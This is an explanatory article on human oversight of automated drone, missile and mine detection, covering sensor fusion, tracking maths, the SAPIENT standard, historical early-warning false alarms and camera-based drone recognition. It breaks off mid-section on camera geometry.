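# Human oversight of automated threat detection with sensor fusion and machine vision

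## What these systems detect and where people come in

Automated threat detection uses sensors and software to find and track objects that might be dangerous and to warn people about them. Airports use it against stray drones, warships against aircraft and missiles, and navies against mines on the seabed. It relies largely on two techniques. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where. Machine vision finds and labels objects in images, including images built from sonar echoes. The operator watches the output and confirms, rejects or passes on the alarms. Human oversight covers the wider arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and stop such a system, and that make them accountable for its use.

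### From a dot to a decision

A radar beside an airport might show a faint dot two kilometres from the runway, about as high as a church tower. It could be a gull, a surveyor's drone or a drone whose pilot means harm. Closing the runway in response to the raw signal takes seven steps: detection, track, classification, identification, threat assessment, alarm and decision.

The radar also receives echoes from buildings, lorries and rain, all mixed with electrical noise, and software keeps only the echoes that stand out far enough from that background. Each of these is called a detection, and it shows only that something is there. Suppliers use the word loosely. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests counter-drone equipment for police and fire services. Its *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025) warns that some systems report any object in view, including birds and airliners,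 while others try to alert the operator only to likely drones. (UAS, for unmanned aircraft system, is the official term for a drone and its controls.) Detection counts from these two kinds of system are therefore not comparable.

Successive detections that fit one moving object form a track, the system's running estimate of that object's position, speed and heading. A track can break when the system stops detecting the object. In a July 2018 letter reported by Insurance Journal (2018), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote that some detection systems lost sight of a drone once it stopped moving. Many radars discard stationary echoes to keep trees and buildings off the screen, which probably removes hovering drones too.

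Classification assigns the object to a kind, such as drone, bird or aircraft. Radar software can classify an object by its speed, the strength of its echo and the small frequency shifts that spinning rotors add. DHS also describes a layout in which radar, radio receivers and microphones locate the object and automatically turn a camera towards it, so that the operator can confirm it by eye. In that layout, the camera picture is the first thing a person judges directly, since everything before it is shown as a symbol.

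Identification establishes which particular object this is, or whose side it is on. Some drones are easy to identify because they broadcast their position throughout their flight. IATA's *Unauthorized UA in the Vicinity of Airports*, guidance from the airlines' trade association, calls these drones cooperative. Military aircraft answer a coded radio query under a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Many manuals use "identification" more narrowly. For DHS it can mean the exact make and model, or the hardware address of the drone's modem. The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018) likewise reserves "identify" for make and model, and treats allegiance as a separate matter. A display can therefore label a drone "identified" and give its model without showing who is flying it or why.

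Threat assessment judges whether the object is dangerous, based on its height, heading, distance from the approach path and intent, which no sensor measures. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) reports a European project's review of more than 200 drone incidents. In a significant share of them, the drone's payload was unknown, which left its purpose in doubt.

Depending on its settings, the system alerts the operator with an alarm at every detection, or only when a track classified as a drone enters a marked zone. Somebody then decides whether to dismiss the alarm, keep watching, send a patrol to look for the pilot, or hold aircraft on the ground. IATA gives this job to an emergency response group made up of the parties concerned, which assesses the impact on the airport and manages the response.

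Whether a person or a machine does each step depends on the setting. For air defence in general, *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes a computer that calculates an object's course and speed, compares them with zones based on the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and ranks the objects if there are several. Operators consult their rules of engagement, and the mode they have chosen determines how much they decide themselves. The table gives typical arrangements, though the details vary between suppliers and navies.

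| Step | Airport drone detection | Warship air defence | Mine hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software | Software | Software or a sonar operator marks echoes that stand out from the seabed |
| Track | Software | Software; operators watch for errors | Little to follow, since most mines lie still; software logs the position |
| Classification | Software proposes, operator checks on camera | Software, from speed, height and flight path; operators can question it | Automatic target recognition (ATR) software proposes, a trained analyst decides |
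| Identification | Operator, using broadcast signals and known flights | IFF equipment asks; the crew weighs the answer | A person, from close-up camera images or a diver's report |
| Threat assessment | Operator or security supervisor | Software ranks, officers judge if time allows | Mine-warfare staff |
| Alarm | Software | Software | Software or analyst reports a mine-like object |
| Decision | Airport, air traffic control and police | Crew approves in manual mode, can only interrupt in automatic mode | Officer in command |

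People do the most in mine hunting, where the object stays put and a team can usually go back for another look. Crews at sea get no second look at an incoming missile, so they rely more on software.

### What the sensors measure

A sensor's weaknesses affect every later step that uses its signal. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* describes the strengths and common failures of sensors that monitor airspace.

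- Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, which give an object's distance, its speed towards or away from the antenna and sometimes its height. Small drones return weak echoes that are easy to confuse with those of birds, and heavy rain or snow makes matters worse.
- Radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot and compare them with a library of known types. They miss a drone that flies a pre-programmed route in radio silence, and the crowded airwaves of a city cause false alarms.
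- Visible-light cameras record detailed pictures that a person or machine-vision software can judge, but darkness and fog defeat them. Magrini, Berlincioni and colleagues (2025), in *Drone Detection with Event Cameras*, add that a drone can vanish against a bright sky, that fast motion blurs it, and that birds, insects and aeroplanes cause confusion.
- Infrared cameras measure heat, for instance from a drone's motors and battery, and so work at night. Their pictures are coarser, and on a hot day the drone stands out less from its surroundings.
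- Microphones record the sound of rotors, typically from no more than a few hundred metres. Wind, traffic and machinery can drown it out or set off a false alarm.
- Active sonar sends a pulse of sound through the water and measures the echoes. Rocks and debris on the seabed can return echoes much like a mine's, and layers of water at different temperatures bend the sound off its expected path.
- Passive sonar sends out nothing and picks up the noise of engines, propellers and pumps. It gives direction more readily than distance. A quiet submarine may escape it, and passing ships and marine animals clutter the signal.

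Cameras are usually used after other sensors. In a US military guide summarised in Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Issues Counter-Drone Sensor Guide Emphasizing Privacy Protections*, their task is to confirm visually what another sensor has already found. Under water, cameras help only at close range. *A Structured Review of Underwater Object Detection Challenges and Solutions* (Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists scattered light, murk, blur and objects that blend into the background among the reasons detection software fails on underwater pictures.

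The sensors fail under different conditions, so a second kind can often detect what the first misses. Even so, 53% of the 144 counter-drone systems in the European review relied on a single technology, mostly radio reception or radar, and 23% combined four or more.

Detection range depends on the site as well as the sensor. Radio noise rises when a crowd fills a stadium. DHS shows an increase of 10 decibels as typical for a receiver inside the venue, and estimates that this probably cuts the receiver's range to about 30% of what it was. The display may not change when this happens, so an operator who doesn't know about the effect will take an empty screen to mean that the sky is clear.

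### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no threat, and a miss is a threat that raises no alarm. For example, radar software may fail to separate a drone from the background, or it may detect and track the drone but label it a bird. The operator gets no alarm in either case, so misses are discovered mainly in tests, where the testers know what they flew.

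DHS has run such tests since 2021. One short-range radar, which used a machine-learning model to tell drones from other objects, located the drone at least once in 65% of flights. It had the drone's position for 54% of the time that terrain and buildings didn't block its line of sight, and for 21% of the total flight time. In half of the flights where it located the drone, it first did so within about 31 seconds of the drone coming into view.

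The FAA has reported a much better result. In April 2025 it flew more than 100 different commercial and home-built drones over two weeks in Cape May, New Jersey. Mobility Engineering's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace* reports that, according to an FAA video about the trial, the equipment detected and identified all of them. Both results can be right, because the equipment differed and a drone can count as detected even if its track is missing for most of the flight. Those gaps matter more than the total number of drones detected to an operator who has to direct a patrol to the spot.

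False alarms increase the number of staff a detection system needs. In its 2018 letter, the FAA complained that systems at airports produced so many that large numbers of people had to monitor them. A trial full of test drones shows little of this burden, because the false alarms come from things like gulls and lorries during everyday operation.

The burden depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that really are threats. In the European incident review, 55% of cases involved pilots who often broke the rules without necessarily meaning harm, 25% involved criminals and 10% terrorists. The review covered only incidents that somebody had thought worth reporting, so the share of real threats among all the objects an airport radar picks up in a week must be far smaller. When the base rate is low, a system that is seldom wrong about any single object can still raise mostly false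 alarms, because it examines so many harmless ones. After a month of false alarms caused by gulls, the operator will expect the next alarm to be a gull too.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system by where the person stands in relation to its control loop, the cycle in which the system takes in data and acts on it. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can interrupt it. A person out of the loop can only review actions afterwards, from logs and recordings.

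The software can warn the airport police about the dot in three ways. With an operator in the loop, it drafts the message and waits for the operator's click. With an operator on the loop, it sends the message after, say, twenty seconds unless the operator cancels it. With nobody in the loop, it sends the message at once, and a supervisor reads the list of messages the next morning. To tell these arrangements apart, one can ask what happens if the operator is looking elsewhere.

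Asking that question is safer than trusting the labels, because usage varies. Bode and Watts's five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, place a person who must approve a target chosen by the machine "on the loop". Their outline of how an air defence system fires places a person who must approve the launch "in the loop". They also argue that the two arrangements can merge in practice, because when the system runs at machine speed, a required approval becomes a veto with a time limit. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) is harsher. It traces "in the loop" to engineering, where it meant a person who could halt the system, and accuses policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to move people further away.

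Terms such as "human in the loop" describe a person's relation to one action, but a single system usually performs many actions. A vendor can truthfully advertise a human in the loop if its airport system requires an operator to click before it alerts the police, even if the system also deletes thousands of bird-like tracks a day that nobody reviews.

### When approval means little

The person who approves the final action sees a red symbol labeled "drone" on a screen. Software has already decided which detections belong together, combined them into a track, chosen the label, and removed the objects that it classed as harmless. An error in any of these steps would not show in the symbol. The operator can check that the rules call for an alert when a red symbol appears in that zone, but the main doubt is whether the object is a drone, which the software decided earlier.

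On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot's software classifies objects by their flight profile and other features of the track. The jet did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which seemed to confirm the classification, although a fault in the jet's own equipment would also have prevented a reply. The Patriot crew made the final decision to launch, with about a minute to act and no information that could have shown the classification to be wrong. Bode and Watts recount that the British inquiry found the classification criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust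 the system. The inquiry also listed the state of the jet's IFF equipment among the contributing factors.

More approvals do not necessarily make a system safer. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that having a human in the loop is sometimes worse than having none, citing ship self-defence systems that have to respond faster than people can. That is hard to dispute when a missile is seconds away, but the argument is weak for a detection near an airport, where there is often time to check a camera image. Even on the ship, people have to decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode.

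*The Pentagon's New C-UAS Handbook* (Forecast International, 2026) reports that a 2026 US military counter-drone handbook recommends using AI to sort, compare and correlate sensor data and flag anomalies, because the volume would overwhelm a person. Small Wars Journal commends the handbook for presenting such tools as a way to reduce overload, not replace judgement. That aim is sensible, but reducing overload can't be fully separated from replacing judgement, because software that sorts the data also determines what the operator will never look at.

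Bode and Watts say operators need three things for their control to be real: an understanding of how the system reaches its results, including its known weaknesses, a sufficient grasp of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. They wrote about weapons, but the conditions also apply to the airport. An operator has grounds to overrule the label if they can open the camera picture, replay the track and call the control tower, and if they know that this radar loses hovering drones. A red symbol and a "confirm" button alone don't give them those grounds. People also shape the outcome earlier, when they design the system and decide which steps to automate and what the operator's screen shows.

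## Combining reports from several sensors

Sensor fusion accounts for much of what an operator can't see behind a red "drone" symbol. Stephanie Johnson, Hunter Moore and Michael Porter reviewed 33 studies of five detection technologies in the *International Journal of Critical Infrastructure Protection*. According to Parker (2026), in *Why Detecting Small Drones Is Harder Than It Seems*, they found no single technology that stayed reliable in all degraded conditions and stressed that obstacles and stray reflections make performance worse in the field than controlled trials suggest.

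That is a good reason to buy a second kind of sensor. Whether the added sensor helps depends on the software, which has to align all reports to the same clock and map, decide which ones describe the same object, update that object's position and weigh the evidence on what it is.

### One clock and one map

A radar reports a distance and a direction from its own antenna. A camera reports a position in its image, and a simple radio receiver may report only that a known type of drone is transmitting somewhere nearby. Before software can compare these reports, it has to convert them to shared coordinates and give each one a time on a shared clock, a process engineers call registration.

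Small errors in timing or alignment can make sensors report the same object in different places. If two sensors' clocks differ by half a second, they will place a drone flying at 20 metres a second at points 10 metres apart. If an installer sets a radar's north mark one degree off, everything that radar reports at two kilometres shifts sideways by 35 metres. Many sensor units find their own position and heading with a GPS receiver and a compass, so they don't need a survey, but steel near the mounting can throw the compass off by more than a degree.

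Registration errors make one object appear on the screen as two symbols that move together but never meet. A gap that widens with the object's distance suggests an error in direction, or in time if it widens with the object's speed. Operators can check for both errors without special equipment, because airliners broadcast their own positions. If the radar symbol appears to the left of the broadcast position for every aircraft all morning, the radar needs realigning.

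### Which reports belong to the same object

Next, the software has to decide whether a new report continues an existing track or starts another, a step engineers call association. Suppose the track of the dot near the airport puts it 2,000 metres from the radar and approaching at 10 metres a second. The software predicts that one second later it will be 1,990 metres away, with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of 10 metres. The radar's measurements have a standard error of 5 metres. Prediction and measurement should typically differ by √(10² + 5²), or about 11 metres, even when both are of the same drone.

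A common rule is to accept any report within three times that distance, here about 34 metres. Engineers call the accepted region a gate. A report at 1,970 metres joins the track, while one at 2,040 metres falls outside the gate and may start a new track. Real trackers apply the same test in two or three dimensions, and often to speed as well.

The misaligned radar's registration error causes another error at this step. Its reports lie 35 metres to one side, just outside a gate of this width, so the software creates a second track and the operator sees two drones where there is one. An engineer can widen the gate to include these reports, but the wider gate may also include a gull flying near the drone.

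When several objects fly close together, the software has to choose among possible pairings of reports and tracks. Simple trackers commit to the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. Others use multiple hypothesis tracking, which keeps several pairings open for a few seconds and drops the ones that later reports contradict. This takes more computing power and can delay a firm answer.

The worst association error for an operator is a swap, in which two objects, such as a drone and a gull, cross paths and the software continues each track with the other's reports. The gull then carries the label "drone" and the confidence built up for it, while the drone is labelled "bird" and may disappear from a display that hides birds. The screen may show no change at the moment of the swap. On replay, a swap can appear as a sudden change in echo strength or manner of flight where the two tracks met,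 which is a good reason to give operators a replay button. Warships face the same problem at higher speeds, and fusion faults were among the problems aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

### Updating the position

Once a report has joined a track, the software must decide how far to move its estimate towards the new measurement. Most trackers use some form of the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It takes a weighted average of prediction and measurement and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. In one dimension, with *P* for the variance of the prediction (its standard error squared) and *R* for the variance of the measurement, the update is:

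- weight *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)
- new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)
- new variance = (1 − *K*) × *P*

For the dot near the airport, *P* is 10², or 100, and *R* is 5², or 25. The weight is 100/125, or 0.8. The prediction was 1,990 metres and the radar measured 1,970, so the new estimate is 1,990 + 0.8 × (−20), or 1,974 metres. The new variance is 0.2 × 100, or 20, which makes the standard error about 4.5 metres, lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement alone. Before the next update, the filter predicts again and increases the variance because the drone may have turned or sped up.

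The filter combines a second sensor's reports in the same way. If a less precise sensor, with a standard error of 20 metres, reports 1,994 metres, its weight is 20/(20 + 400), about 5%, and it moves the estimate by one metre. The filter gives imprecise sensors little weight, provided that someone has specified their large standard errors.

That proviso matters because engineers set *R* in advance, often from the maker's data sheet. If rain makes the radar's real errors four times larger and nobody changes *R*, the track jumps about while the display still shows a small circle of uncertainty around it. The opposite fault is to expect too little movement. A filter tuned for steady flight keeps the track going straight after the drone has stopped to hover, so the next reports fall outside the gate and the system drops the track. Both faults show up in the log. In a well-tuned filter, the differences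 between measurement and prediction scatter evenly around zero, and about 95% of them stay within two of their expected standard errors. If they keep falling on the same side of zero, the tuning or the registration is wrong.

The filter also assumes that each measurement adds new information. Suppose the report of 1,970 metres reaches the fusion computer twice, once directly and once through a neighbouring site that passes on what it receives. The software treats the copy as a second measurement, gives it a weight of 44% and reduces the standard error from 4.5 metres to 3.3, even though the copy adds no information. Labelling every report with its origin lets the software discard the copy. Where the origin is unknown, a cautious method called covariance intersection avoids the false gain in precision. In one dimension, it amounts to keeping the more precise of two reports and ignoring the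 other.

### Weighing the evidence on what it is

The same mistake does more harm when the software combines evidence about what an object is. The calculation uses likelihood ratios. If a radar labels 80% of drones and 8% of other objects as drones, its "drone" label is ten times more probable for a drone than for another object, so the likelihood ratio is 10. A camera that labels 80% of drones and 4% of other objects as drones has a likelihood ratio of 20.

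If 1% of the tracks near the airport are drones, the odds that a track is a drone are 1 to 99 before any sensor labels it. Each label multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so the two labels, with ratios of 10 and 20, raise the odds to 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the two sensors make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the same large bird fools both the radar and the camera, because its echo is as strong as a drone's and its outline looks like a drone's at a distance. When the radar is wrong, the camera is then much more likely to be wrong too, so its label multiplies the odds by only 2. The odds are then 20 to 99, and the probability is about 17%.

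Counting tracks makes the difference easier to see. The table follows 10,000 of them.

| Tracks | Drones | Other objects | Share that are drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Radar label is "drone" | 80 | 792 | 9% |
| Both labels are "drone", errors independent | 64 | 32 | 67% |
| Both labels are "drone", same birds fool both | 64 | 317 | 17% |

In the last two rows, the camera is equally good by itself, mislabeling 4% of all harmless objects, or about 396. The rows differ in which objects it mislabels. In the last row, 317 of the 396 are objects the radar had also mislabeled. A supplier who tests the two sensors separately will measure likelihood ratios of 10 and 20, multiply them in good faith and promise 67%. The 17% in the last row will only show up in a test that uses the same objects for both sensors and includes plenty of large birds.

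Dependence can come from the environment, as with the bird, or from the design. Two cameras with software trained on the same pictures will tend to misread the same silhouettes. A camera program that takes the radar's label as an input does not independently confirm the radar's result. The operator can also create dependence by looking at a blurred shape after the screen has labeled it a drone.

A camera's failure to label an object a drone can also be evidence. Using the figures above, if the camera has a clear view, the missing label cuts the probability that the object is a drone from the radar's 9% to about 2%. In fog, the missing label is not evidence, and the probability should stay at 9%. Fusion software therefore has to account for whether each sensor could have detected the object at that moment, and anyone who reads its output needs this information too.

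### Raw data, features or decisions

Designers can combine sensors at three points in the processing, and the choice largely determines what an operator can check afterwards.

Fusing raw data means merging the sensors' signals before searching them for drones, for instance by laying an infrared picture over an ordinary one, pixel by pixel. This can reveal objects that other fusion methods miss, because a drone too faint to stand out in either picture may be visible in the combined one. It also requires fast data links and very precise alignment. The operator can look at the pictures but has no separate detection results from the two cameras to compare.

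With learned features, a neural network is trained to reduce each sensor's data to a list of useful numbers, and another network turns the combined lists into a label. People can't interpret these numbers. An operator who doubts the label can check the original recordings, if the system kept them, but can't tell from the label whether it was based mainly on the sound, the echo or the picture.

When software fuses finished decisions, each sensor supplies its own label, position and degree of confidence. This loses some information, because a signal too faint for one sensor to report can't support a faint signal from another. The sensors must also be calibrated so that their confidence figures are comparable. However, the display can show each sensor's result separately, such as "drone" from the radar, "bird" from the camera and nothing from the microphone, which gives the operator more to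 check than other fusion methods do. Disagreement between sensors is often the first visible sign that one of them is wrong, and a single fused label hides it. Seeing the separate labels helps little unless the operator can also open the camera image or radar echo behind each one, since the labels can't be checked without that evidence.

A system can also run a feature-level network for its accuracy and display each sensor's separate result beside the fused one. This takes more computing power and screen space, but it would answer much of the objection to learned features.

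### Two experiments with learned features

Researchers have recently favoured feature-level fusion with a transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input based on the other parts. In *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder*, Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues (2026) used a small radar and a directional microphone to record four models of DJI drone outdoors, along with scenes without a drone. One network learned features from the radar data and another from the raw sound. The transformer combined these features to detect whether a drone was present and identify its model. The team held back 15% of the samples for testing.

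With both sensors, the system correctly determined whether a drone was present, and which model it was, in every test sample. Sound alone detected drones with 99.88% accuracy and identified the model with 84.33% accuracy. Radar alone scored 76.55% and 16.28%. Drones made up about 77% of the samples collected, so on a test set with the same mix, answering "drone" every time would do as well as radar at detection. Guessing at random among the four models would be right 25% of the time, which is better than radar did at identifying them.

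Ganganath and colleagues then added artificial noise. When the signal was about 250 times as strong as the noise (24 decibels), the fused system's detection accuracy was 99.87%, but its accuracy in identifying the drone's model fell from 100% to 59.66%. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise (6 decibels), detection accuracy was 93.56%, compared with 77.76% for sound alone. Radar helped the system notice a drone through noise, which is what a guard mostly needs, but it could not make up for the lost sound in identifying the model.

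The perfect score should be read with some caution. Each radar recording held 256 frames at 40 milliseconds a frame, or about ten seconds. If each frame counted as one sample, the 2,048 samples per drone came from about eight recordings. The paper doesn't describe keeping whole flights separate between training and testing, so most of the test samples may have been recorded within a fraction of a second of samples used in training.

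*A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (Larrat, 2025) raises a similar but more serious doubt. The study used radar data, sound, ordinary video and infrared video, and reports 98.1% accuracy on 160 test samples. The network made three mistakes, classifying one bird as an aeroplane and two drones as helicopters. But Larrat copied the recordings until there were 200 samples for each kind of sensor before shuffling all 800 and dividing them into training, validation and test sets. The study reports 40 original videos of each type, so each appeared five times. With 55% of the samples in the training set, a random shuffle would leave a given test video with at least one exact copy in training about 96% of the time, so the network could have scored well largely by recognising recordings it had already seen.

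The study also does not seem to test fusion in the sense used here. The radar data came from a different collection than the sound and video, so radar and camera never recorded the same object at the same time. The 800 samples pool 200 from each of the four sensor types, which suggests that the network judged one sensor's recording at a time. All the "background" samples were sound recordings and none of the "airplane" samples were, so a sample's format alone helped identify its class.

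A buyer therefore can't learn much from either experiment about how a fused system will perform at a new site. The noise test is more useful because it shows which sensor the fused answer depended on. A buyer can ask any supplier for the same results: the score for each sensor alone, and the fused score with each sensor degraded in turn, on flights not used in training.

### SAPIENT, a standard for fusing decisions

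The British Ministry of Defence chose to fuse decisions in SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), which its research laboratory, Dstl, developed with several companies and Durham University. *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)* (Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) describes a first version, meant to spare guards from watching banks of screens. Each sensor unit analyses its own data and sends a short message stating what it has detected, where, and with what confidence. A central module fuses the messages, assesses the threat and directs the sensors.

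Several features affect oversight. Each unit is limited to one type of sensor, so all fusion takes place in the central module, which makes it harder for the same evidence to be counted twice unnoticed. The module keeps a model of each sensor's actual performance, including its false alarms. Operators mark the zones and kinds of threat that matter to them, and the module ranks its alerts accordingly, attaching a confidence figure and, where possible, an image. Sensors do not stream their raw data, but the module can request an image of a particular detection for the operator to verify. It also issues a warning when gaps in coverage leave its assessment of an area too uncertain, which partly solves the problem of operators mistaking an empty screen for a clear sky.

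Designers usually set a sensor to report a detection only when its confidence is at least 50%. Some of the SAPIENT sensors reported detections at confidences as low as 20%, because the central module could drop reports that didn't fit with those from other sensors. Two low-confidence reports that agree can then together trigger an alert. The danger is that the module may drop a correct report when only one sensor has a view of the intruder. Sensors can also filter out detections before reporting them. During the demonstration, a laser scanner classed some detections as noise and sent nothing about them to the central module or the operator's screen.

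That demonstration involved people and vehicles on the ground. The team placed two steerable cameras, three thermal cameras, four radars and four laser scanners around a fenced compound, with more overlap than a real site would have. In the last scenario, the mock attackers disabled a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal camera on one side. The units reported the tampering, and the module turned a camera and another radar towards the gap. Thomas and colleagues write that fusion without raw data "appeared to have acceptable accuracy", but they gathered no performance figures. They also did not record the steerable cameras' video, and could not reconstruct what those cameras had done. Anyone who fuses decisions needs to store the underlying data at the sensor, or investigators of an incident will have only the sensors' conclusions.

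The design has since spread to counter-drone work. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) describes how the central module, now called the fusion node, can direct a camera to look at a point, check it for threats and return to its normal scan. The node can also lower a sensor's sensitivity when one sector produces too many false alarms. This spares the operator some pointless alerts but increases the chance of missing a threat in that sector, so the display ought to show that the setting has changed. According to the same article, a newer message format uses about 60% less bandwidth.

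SAPIENT is now the ministry's standard for counter-drone systems, and the British standards body publishes version 2.0 of the specification as BSI Flex 335 (BSI, 2024). NATO's endorsement has taken longer. Savage's *NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard* (2023) reported a plan for a formal standardisation agreement, which 14 countries would have to approve in a process beginning in 2024. The British government's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, now says that NATO will use SAPIENT as the basis of a standard recommendation, a weaker instrument that members follow voluntarily. Dutch forces have already relied on SAPIENT-compliant equipment, at the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, according to the government case study *Security breach averted*. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter also describes equipment with version 2.0 interfaces at a NATO counter-drone event in Romania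 in April 2026.

A common message format lets a buyer replace a poor sensor without rebuilding the system, and it lets an auditor read one kind of record. The standard specifies what information the components exchange, but makers decide how the components work and can keep their methods secret. Dstl's free test software checks whether a component's messages follow the format. Messages that pass can still be wrong. Two compliant cameras from different firms could contain software trained on the same pictures and so tend to make the same mistakes, and neither their messages nor the test would reveal this.

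### Missile warning and the two-sensor rule

The United States deals with dependent errors in nuclear early warning by requiring two sensor types that work on different physical principles, an approach officials call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect echoes from the missile later in its flight. A warning counts as confirmed when both report an attack. Sunlight can cause false alarms in a heat sensor and the Moon can cause them in a radar, but it is hard to think of a natural event that would cause matching false alarms in both within minutes.

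On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computer classified them as missiles. Officers at the North American air defence command, NORAD, had no warning satellites to check against. One reason to doubt the alarm was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Infrared satellites came into service in the early 1970s, and the two-sensor requirement seems to have come more from having both radar and satellites than from any single false alarm. Three later false alarms show what such a rule can catch and where it is not enough on its own.

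On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack because data simulating one had got into the live warning computer. Officers contacted the radar stations and examined data directly from the satellites. Neither source showed any launches, and within about six minutes the officers had concluded that there was no attack, although fighters had already taken off. The Air Force later built a separate test site to keep simulated attacks off the live system.

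On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers noticed that the numbers changed with no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. They asked NORAD, whose satellites and radars had detected nothing. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a failing chip in the communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages formatted as attack reports with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Engineers later changed the test messages and added automatic checks for garbled ones.

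The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Colleagues who examined the satellite's optical picture could not find a missile. Ground radars detected nothing either, though a real missile would still have been below their horizon at that stage. Petrov said later that he also distrusted the new system and thought five missiles were far too few for a first strike. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the alarm.

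The 1983 case resembles that of the large bird. All five launch reports came from one satellite system looking at one patch of sunlit cloud, so together they were little more than one piece of evidence, and each report after the first should have changed the odds very little. A second type of sensor is the right remedy for this kind of error, if there is time to wait for its report.

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors were working properly. The errors arose in the computer and communications equipment that carried their results to the screen. Adding more types of sensor would not have prevented either alarm, and a simulated attack can include simulated reports from both satellites and radars. People found the errors because they could bypass the fused picture and check directly with the sensor sites. Operators of smaller systems also need a way to check the sensors directly.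 If the camera picture reaches an airport operator only through the fusion computer, a fault in that computer can corrupt both the alarm and the means of checking it.

An airport that requires two sensors to agree also misses more drones. If the radar and camera described earlier make independent errors, an alarm that needs both labels catches 64 of the 100 drones and produces 32 false alarms, while an alarm that needs either one catches 96 drones and produces about 1,160 false alarms. An airport can use different rules for different responses. It can turn a camera towards the object or send a patrol when one sensor reports a drone, but wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm it before closing the runway.

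## Recognising drones, birds and aircraft in camera images

When radar and other sensors disagree, operators usually turn to the camera. In most systems, software has already drawn a box round part of the picture and labelled it. The label's usefulness depends largely on how many pixels the object covers.

### Pointing the camera

A camera that can show a small, distant drone covers only a small patch of sky. With a 100 mm lens and a sensor of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each 5 micrometres wide, the view is about 5.5 degrees wide and 3 degrees high. Covering the sky in every direction, from the horizon up to 30 degrees, would take about 660 such views. At one second each, a full search takes 11 minutes, during which a drone flying at 10 metres a second could travel more than 6 kilometres.

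Most systems therefore point the camera at something a radar or radio receiver has already found, which engineers call cueing. Shafiq (2023), in *Drone Detection and Classification using Machine Learning*, combined a radar with a steerable camera in this way and reported fewer false detections. The radar has to be fairly accurate, because the drone stays in the picture if the direction is off by one degree but not if it is off by three.

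A cued camera can reveal the radar's false alarms but not its misses, because it is pointed only where the radar has reported something. Finding missed objects requires a camera that searches independently of the radar. Fixed wide-angle cameras can cover the whole sky, but a 10 mm lens puts only a tenth as many pixels across each object as a 100 mm lens on the same sensor, so they detect small drones only at close range.

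### From a frame to a track

Many drone detectors use a YOLO network ("you only look once"), a neural network that finds and labels all the objects in a picture in one pass. Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025), in *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*, built one that finished in the top three of the 2025 Drone-vs-Bird challenge, a contest to find drones in videos where birds often appear too. It works in four steps:

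1. The software cuts each video frame into four overlapping tiles, then shrinks the tiles and the whole frame to the network's input size of 640 pixels.
2. The network returns boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software discards boxes that score below 0.375. Where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It compares each frame with the six before and the six after. If a drone appears on both sides of a gap, the software fills the gap with an estimated box and gives it half the average score of its neighbours.

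The last two steps affect what an operator can check. A drone that scores 0.37 gets no box on the screen, and an estimated box marks a drone in a frame where the network found none. A display should draw estimated boxes differently from detected ones. Looking six frames ahead also delays a live picture by about a quarter of a second at 25 frames a second.

Confidence scores are also easy to misread. Shafiq reports confidence above 95%, but this is the network's own score, and it doesn't show how often the network is right unless someone has checked its calibration.

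Linking detection boxes across frames provides evidence that a single frame lacks, such as whether the object flaps, glides or hovers. The winners of the previous Drone-vs-Bird challenge examined eight pictures from each track before deciding how likely the tracked object was to be a drone. Laroca and colleagues tried a second network that rechecked single boxes, but dropped it because it rejected many real drones along with the false alarms.

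### Why distance matters so much

The number of pixels across an object follows from simple geometry:

pixels across = (object size × focal length) / (distance × pixel size)

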